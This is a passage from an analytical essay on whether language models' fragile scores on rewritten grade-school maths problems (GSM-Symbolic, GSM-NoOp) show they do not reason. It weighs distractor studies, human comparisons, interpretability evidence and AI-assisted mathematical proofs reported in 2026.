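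With 117 questions, a score near 95% is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, so the result rules out a large drop but not a modest one. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their agreement was poor, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were close to zero whichever judge screened the clauses.

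The more serious problem is that a model did the screening. If models tend to treat certain irrelevant clauses as relevant, the screening model will tend to reject those clauses, and the remaining questions will be easy for models. This may have happened with one rejected clause, which said an item had been on sale for €12 last month. If the question gave a current price, a careful reader would ignore last month's, as in Liam's case.

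Qu and Gomes had a person choose the clauses instead. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three for each template, and the person picked one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, and the score of Gemma2-9B's instruct version fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. Human selection therefore didn't remove the effect in these two 2024 models. But it may have favoured tempting clauses, which a reader could often think were meant to affect the answer.

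They also wrote harmless clauses about as long as the distracting ones. When these contained the same numbers, Llama lost 5.2 points and Gemma lost 7.6. When they contained no numbers, neither model lost more than a point. Most of the loss from the distracting clauses therefore comes from what they seem to call for, rather than from the extra text or numbers.

An experiment on Llama's internal workings supports this. Qu and Gomes copied the model's internal representation of a harmless version of a question into its processing of the distracting version. Copying it in an early layer fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but copying it at layer 36 of 80 had almost no effect. Their other experiments indicate that the model selects its operations at about that layer, before it fills in the numbers. The clause therefore seems to make the model select the wrong calculation.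 Someone who misunderstood the question would also choose the wrong calculation, so the experiment shows where the model fails but not whether the clause was fair.

### Newer models and other tests

Newer models seem harder to distract, but the results depend on the test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models by adding irrelevant but plausible sentences to the original 100 questions, at up to five levels of severity. A model counted as collapsing if its accuracy at any level fell below 80% of its normal score. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed, at the mildest level. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and even Microsoft's small phi4-mini stayed above that threshold.

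Phi4-mini was the weakest of the four on the unaltered questions (72%, against 89% for GPT-4o-mini), so resistance to distraction doesn't simply follow from being good at maths. A language model also screened these sentences, which may have removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did less well in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that it and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% in accuracy on school problems after the researchers added two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) also used Bangla problems, and tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They did better than ordinary models, one of which lost 40.7 points, but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points while writing about five times as much text. The most damaging details were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question. Both studies changed the language as well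 as the questions, so their results are weak evidence of how these models would do on GSM-NoOp in English.

Training may help models handle irrelevant material. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built artificial problems with precisely controlled amounts of such material. It led models to choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes. Models trained on strongly distracting problems did better, including on kinds of problem that were not in their training.

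### How people do

Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on GSM-NoOp, so there is no direct way to tell whether its clauses would fool a careful person. But Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems.

The closest comparison uses harder problems. In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) gave 25 problems about counting combinations to 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18, all with experience of maths competitions. Each problem had five versions, and each student saw only one of them. In one problem, three girls divide nine pearls among themselves. The distracting version adds that the girls are divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes.

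The researchers compared GPT-4 with the five best students in each group of seven. The students solved 78% of the ordinary versions and 64% of the distracting ones, while GPT-4 solved 82% and 77%. Neither drop was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that rewording doesn't affect human performance, but a 14-point drop in such a small study is weak support for that. Few readers would think the divers' breath had anything to do with the pearls, so these students may have faced easier distractions than the models did on GSM-NoOp.

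## Do fragile scores show that models do not reason?

A low score on rewritten questions shows how often a model gets the answer right. Whether the model reasons is a question about how it gets there, and it takes an argument to connect the two. *GSM-Symbolic* never sets that argument out step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. Anyone who solves a problem by reasoning can also solve its variants.
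2. Language models often fail the variants.
3. Arithmetic slips, contamination, the format of the prompt and unclear wording do not explain these failures.
4. Pattern matching does explain them.

Therefore, language models match patterns and do not reason.

There is something to each premise, but none of them is as strong as the conclusion requires.

### What people have claimed

GSM-Symbolic ends with the fairly cautious claim that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logic.

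Mehrdad Farajtabar, its senior author, made bolder claims on the social network X. He wrote that the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning in language models", and that changing names could alter results by about 10%. He also asked whether more data, bigger models or more computing power could solve the problem, and answered "We don't think so!", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his view that handling harder questions would probably take "exponentially more data".

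The 10% figure describes how far scores moved from one set of 100 questions to another, not a fall in the average. The average stayed fairly close to the original score when only the names changed.

The newspaper's headline went further still, adding that AI bots "possibly never will" think. The newspaper also told readers who answered 190 to the question about Oliver's kiwis that they had beaten more than 20 leading models. GSM-Symbolic prints wrong answers to that question from only two models, and o1-preview got 77.4% of the GSM-NoOp questions right.

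In October 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the results in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning* as an addition to a longer record of similar failures. He pointed to a 2017 study of distracting sentences, to the illegal moves models make in chess, and to multiplication, where models do worse as the numbers get longer. Marcus has argued since 2001 that AI needs symbol manipulation, which means representing knowledge with variables and operations on them, as algebra does. The rule behind Sophie's toys, x + y + z + ans = total, is a small example, because it holds whatever the numbers are. He wants to combine symbol manipulation with neural networks.

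His case is broader than the Apple paper's because it draws on many tasks. But he compares the models' multiplication with a calculator's, which is always right. People also get worse at multiplication as the numbers get longer, and few would say that a calculator reasons better than a person does. The comparison is much better evidence for his claim that the models are unreliable than for a claim about reasoning.

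Some critics accept GSM-Symbolic's measurements but don't think they show that models cannot reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the March 2026 replication that screened out ambiguous clauses, says the paper's observations are valid for the models of mid-2024 but no longer describe the best ones. It adds that a near-perfect score on grade-school maths wouldn't show that a model can "truly reason". Długosz and colleagues warn that blanket claims about reasoning may be "statistically premature and mechanistically misleading".

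### Do reasoners always solve the variants?

Mirzadeh and colleagues base this premise on an imagined student who always solves the ten grade-school questions on a test and never solves the ten high-school ones. If we treated each of her answers as a fair coin flip, her score would have a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 marks. Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that this would describe her badly, because her score is always 10.

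But the example assumes that she never makes a mistake on a question she understands. In a footnote, the authors concede that real people do, and they list arithmetic mistakes and "overlooking information during reasoning" as examples of "non-reasoning factors". They believe the resulting variation is extremely small on such easy questions, especially for people who can write down their working, but they give no measurements.

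This concession separates having an ability from using it faultlessly. Someone who knows how to add can still miscopy a digit. The premise should therefore say that a reasoner solves *nearly all* the variants, and we then need to know how many failures are too many. GPT-4o averaged 94.9% on the main set, the same score a solver would get on four-step problems by getting each step right 98.7% of the time. Such a solver could be a competent but slightly careless student. Phi-2, which solved about 40% of the variants, plainly has no dependable method.

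The concession also makes GSM-NoOp harder to interpret. If a student can overlook a relevant clause and still be reasoning, a student who wrongly uses an irrelevant one may be reasoning too.

A better version of the premise rests on the pattern of failures instead of their number. Under greedy decoding, a model that solves Sophie's problem and fails Priya's does so because of a difference in the text. If the cause is a name, the model isn't relying purely on a rule that ignores names. I find this the most persuasive part of GSM-Symbolic's case.

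Fragile scores show that irrelevant features can interfere with whatever the model is doing. They don't show that the model isn't reasoning, because irrelevant features can also interfere with a process that follows rules.

### Which models fail?

The second premise is true of some models on some tests. When only names and numbers changed, eight of the 20 models in the rerun had a significant drop, while GPT-4o's published score moved by a tenth of a point. Adding clauses that changed the calculation greatly lowered the small models' scores but didn't lower o1-preview's. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered the scores of all 25 models.

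The results support the conclusion that some 2024 models were fragile when the numbers changed, and that the 25 models tested were easy to distract, although some of the distracting clauses were ambiguous. They can't support a claim about language models in general, because most of the models tested were small and such a claim would also cover systems that nobody had built in 2024.

An argument from the design of the models might show that they do not reason. Nearly all language models are transformers, and *GSM-Symbolic* reviews theoretical work on what transformers cannot compute. However, the models in the study had space to write out intermediate steps, and the paper notes that this kind of extra memory can relieve these limits.

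### Have the other explanations run out?

Rival explanations can explain most of the score drops that occurred after names and numbers were changed. Larger numbers accounted for the drop in four of the eight affected models, and reliance on learned patterns was the only remaining explanation for just two.

GSM-Symbolic suggests contamination as a reason why scores on the original questions were so high. If Gemma2-9B had seen those questions in training, its 87.0% on them would be inflated, and its 79.1% on the variants would be the better measure of its ability. That would explain the drop but not how the model solved the variants it got right, which is awkward for the paper's argument that models do not reason.

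The rival explanations account less well for the GSM-NoOp results. Ambiguity can explain many of the mistakes, but not o1-preview's use of last year's prices to calculate what Liam should pay. Llama-3.3-70B's score also fell by 17 points on problems with added clauses that a person had chosen as irrelevant.

An argument by elimination works only if it rules out every other explanation. A model might instead fail because it loses track of which number belongs to which object, or because it has learned to assume that everything in a school problem is relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest something close to the second explanation when they say that the training data probably included only the information needed for each solution. A model with that habit starts from a false assumption about the question, but it could still reason well from there.

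### Is pattern matching the opposite of reasoning?

"Pattern matching" can mean recalling an answer or reusing the steps of a solution. These make different predictions, and both differ from applying general rules:

| How a model might work | New numbers | New numbers and an irrelevant clause | Familiar steps in a new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a stored answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
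| Reuses stored solution steps | Succeeds | May fail if the clause resembles a stored step | May fail |
| Applies general rules | Succeeds, apart from slips | Succeeds, apart from slips | Succeeds, apart from slips |

Most of the models got many of the variants right, so recalling answers can't fully explain their scores. The dispute is over whether models reuse steps from their training data or apply rules.

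The best evidence for reuse comes from studies that compare a model's successes with its training data. The Apple team did not do this, but *GSM-Symbolic* cites two studies that did. Razeghi and colleagues found that models do better on material that appears more often in their training data. Dziri and colleagues broke problems down into networks of calculations and found that the networks behind correct answers appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong ones.

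There is also evidence against it. For example, Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better when the prompt included eight solved copies of the same problem.

Even if the models do reuse steps, it is unclear whether GSM-Symbolic's definition of reasoning rules them out. The definition excludes "mimicking" steps encountered before, but GSM-Symbolic also counts applying known steps to larger inputs, and combining them to solve a new problem, as signs of reasoning. Children learn from worked examples to subtract the known parts from a total, and then do it with toys they have never seen. Most of us would call that a modest kind of reasoning.

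Farajtabar made a similar point on X, calling what the models do "still a [weak] type of reasoning", though not a genuine one by other definitions. If he is right, the argument's conclusion should be that the models reason weakly.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, takes a similar position in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). He describes the process as "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In the same article, Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, says he wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever we call it. Whether a system does that seems a more useful question than whether it reasons, because we can test it.

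### Evidence of other kinds

Four of the paper's six authors also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested models trained to reason at length on puzzles. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks between pegs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, or 255 moves, even when the prompt included the algorithm. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that models were cutting long answers short, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models did very well when asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the largest towers and the disputed river crossings. They replied that mistakes on the 255-move puzzle typically came at around move 40,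 well before length was a problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move version almost perfectly, so a steady rate of careless slips wouldn't explain such early mistakes either. The models did fail to carry out a long procedure, although they could write down the rule for it (perhaps from memory, as the puzzle is famous). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a training quirk caused the results and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have it, but the article gives no data for this.

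Another approach is to look inside a model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. It solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and did well on problems with 21 operations, though it had trained on problems with no more than 15. The researchers then used probes, which read information out of a network's internal activity, and found that the model had already computed which quantities it would need before it wrote anything.

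Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that we can learn almost nothing about real language models from this experiment. The sentences all follow one template and make little sense, and the network had learned no ordinary language. Arithmetic wraps around at 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies between them. Davis accepts that the network learned to write the shortest solution, almost always avoiding unnecessary calculations, and that if this system can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too. I think this last concession gives the experiment about the right weight. The experiment shows that training a network to predict the next token *can* produce planning, which is evidence against the idea that such training only ever yields superficial matching, but it doesn't show that Gemma2-9B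 plans.

Researchers have also used small artificial experiments to argue that models do not reason. In August 2025, a team at Arizona State University concluded from one that written reasoning only copies patterns from training. Their model did noticeably worse on problems that needed even slightly more steps than those in its training data, roughly the opposite of what Ye, Xu and colleagues found. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, made the same objection as Davis, that a toy model can't support broad conclusions about real ones. The paper also included an example from a real model, which contradicted itself about whether 1776 was a leap year. The Decoder, in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, reports that GPT-5-Thinking solved that task easily.

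Qu and Gomes provide the most relevant evidence for a full-sized model. They found that Llama-3.3-70B seems to select its operations before it fills in the numbers. This looks like a method with slots for values, which is consistent with both reusing abstract steps and using general rules.

The steps that models write out are less informative than they look. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments:

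- Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer.
- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.
- A study of open reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their steps had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions.

On the other hand, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that leading models' written reasoning rarely showed the kinds of unfaithfulness it tested for, such as switching arguments between equivalent questions. The rates ran from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a consistent explanation can still play no part in producing the answer. Sensible-looking steps are therefore weak evidence that a model reasons,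 and if the model works out its answer elsewhere in the network, meaningless steps are weak evidence against reasoning too.

### Proofs of open problems in 2026

The paper's definition of reasoning requires a novel goal, and Priya's problem was barely novel. By late 2026, AI systems were helping to reach goals that were clearly novel.

In November, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported two such results on fluid flow in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy AI assistance, that the Euler equations for a fluid without friction can break down in finite time with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

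In early August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a type of algebraic structure. Another was a proof that the multicolour Ramsey number, a quantity in combinatorics, grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours rises. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

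These results avoid two weaknesses of GSM8K as evidence. The models could not have memorized these proofs, because no one had written them before. A word problem's answer can be right by luck, but a proof consists of logical steps, and software such as Lean can check each one. Taken as a whole, the systems that produced these proofs seem to meet GSM-Symbolic's definition of reasoning.

One could reply that the steps were imitations even if the goals were new. Tao (2026) explained in September that an earlier proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, which allowed an outside force, extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. That approach builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. But human mathematicians extend one another's methods all the time, so a definition of reasoning that excluded such work would exclude most of mathematics.

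It is harder to say which part of the system did the reasoning. In November, Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He adds that it relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Lean is symbolic machinery of the general kind that Marcus recommended in 2024, so he can fairly claim that the result partly supports his view. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without changing much outside chess. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that Buckmaster had also called the recent events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

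Human guidance can't explain every result. De Toffoli and Duede say that AI generated the Navier-Stokes solution OpenAI announced in September. When OpenAI released more results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained instead about how little the company had disclosed. Outsiders didn't know how often the system failed, or whether it wrote each proof in one attempt or tried repeatedly, with Lean checking each attempt.

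A system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever a proof checker accepts could prove something new even if each attempt came from Kambhampati's approximate retrieval. The attempts would still have to be very good, since blind guessing would never find a long proof. Shojaee and colleagues argue that access to external formal tools raises a model's scores without improving its reasoning, so they might credit the whole system rather than the model. Bubeck says an OpenAI model that solved another open problem in May 2026 reasoned as a human would, without Lean. But Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that model's working, so outsiders can't examine the original.

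Farajtabar's pessimism about scaling looks much less accurate than it did in 2024, at least as a forecast of what systems built on language models could do. This doesn't settle whether scale alone was enough, because developers have also trained models specifically to reason, given them tools and had many of them work together.

Language models' abilities also remain uneven. Gowers called OpenAI's August results "extraordinarily impressive", but didn't think language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He noted that most of the famous problems they had solved by then required a counterexample. A system could be very good at finding counterexamples and still be misled by an irrelevant detail in a word problem, such as the size of some kiwis.

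None of this shows how the models of 2024 worked. Gemma2-9B has not changed since then, and a proof about fluids by a far more capable system can't settle whether Gemma2-9B applied a rule to the problem about Priya's toys or reused steps from a similar one.
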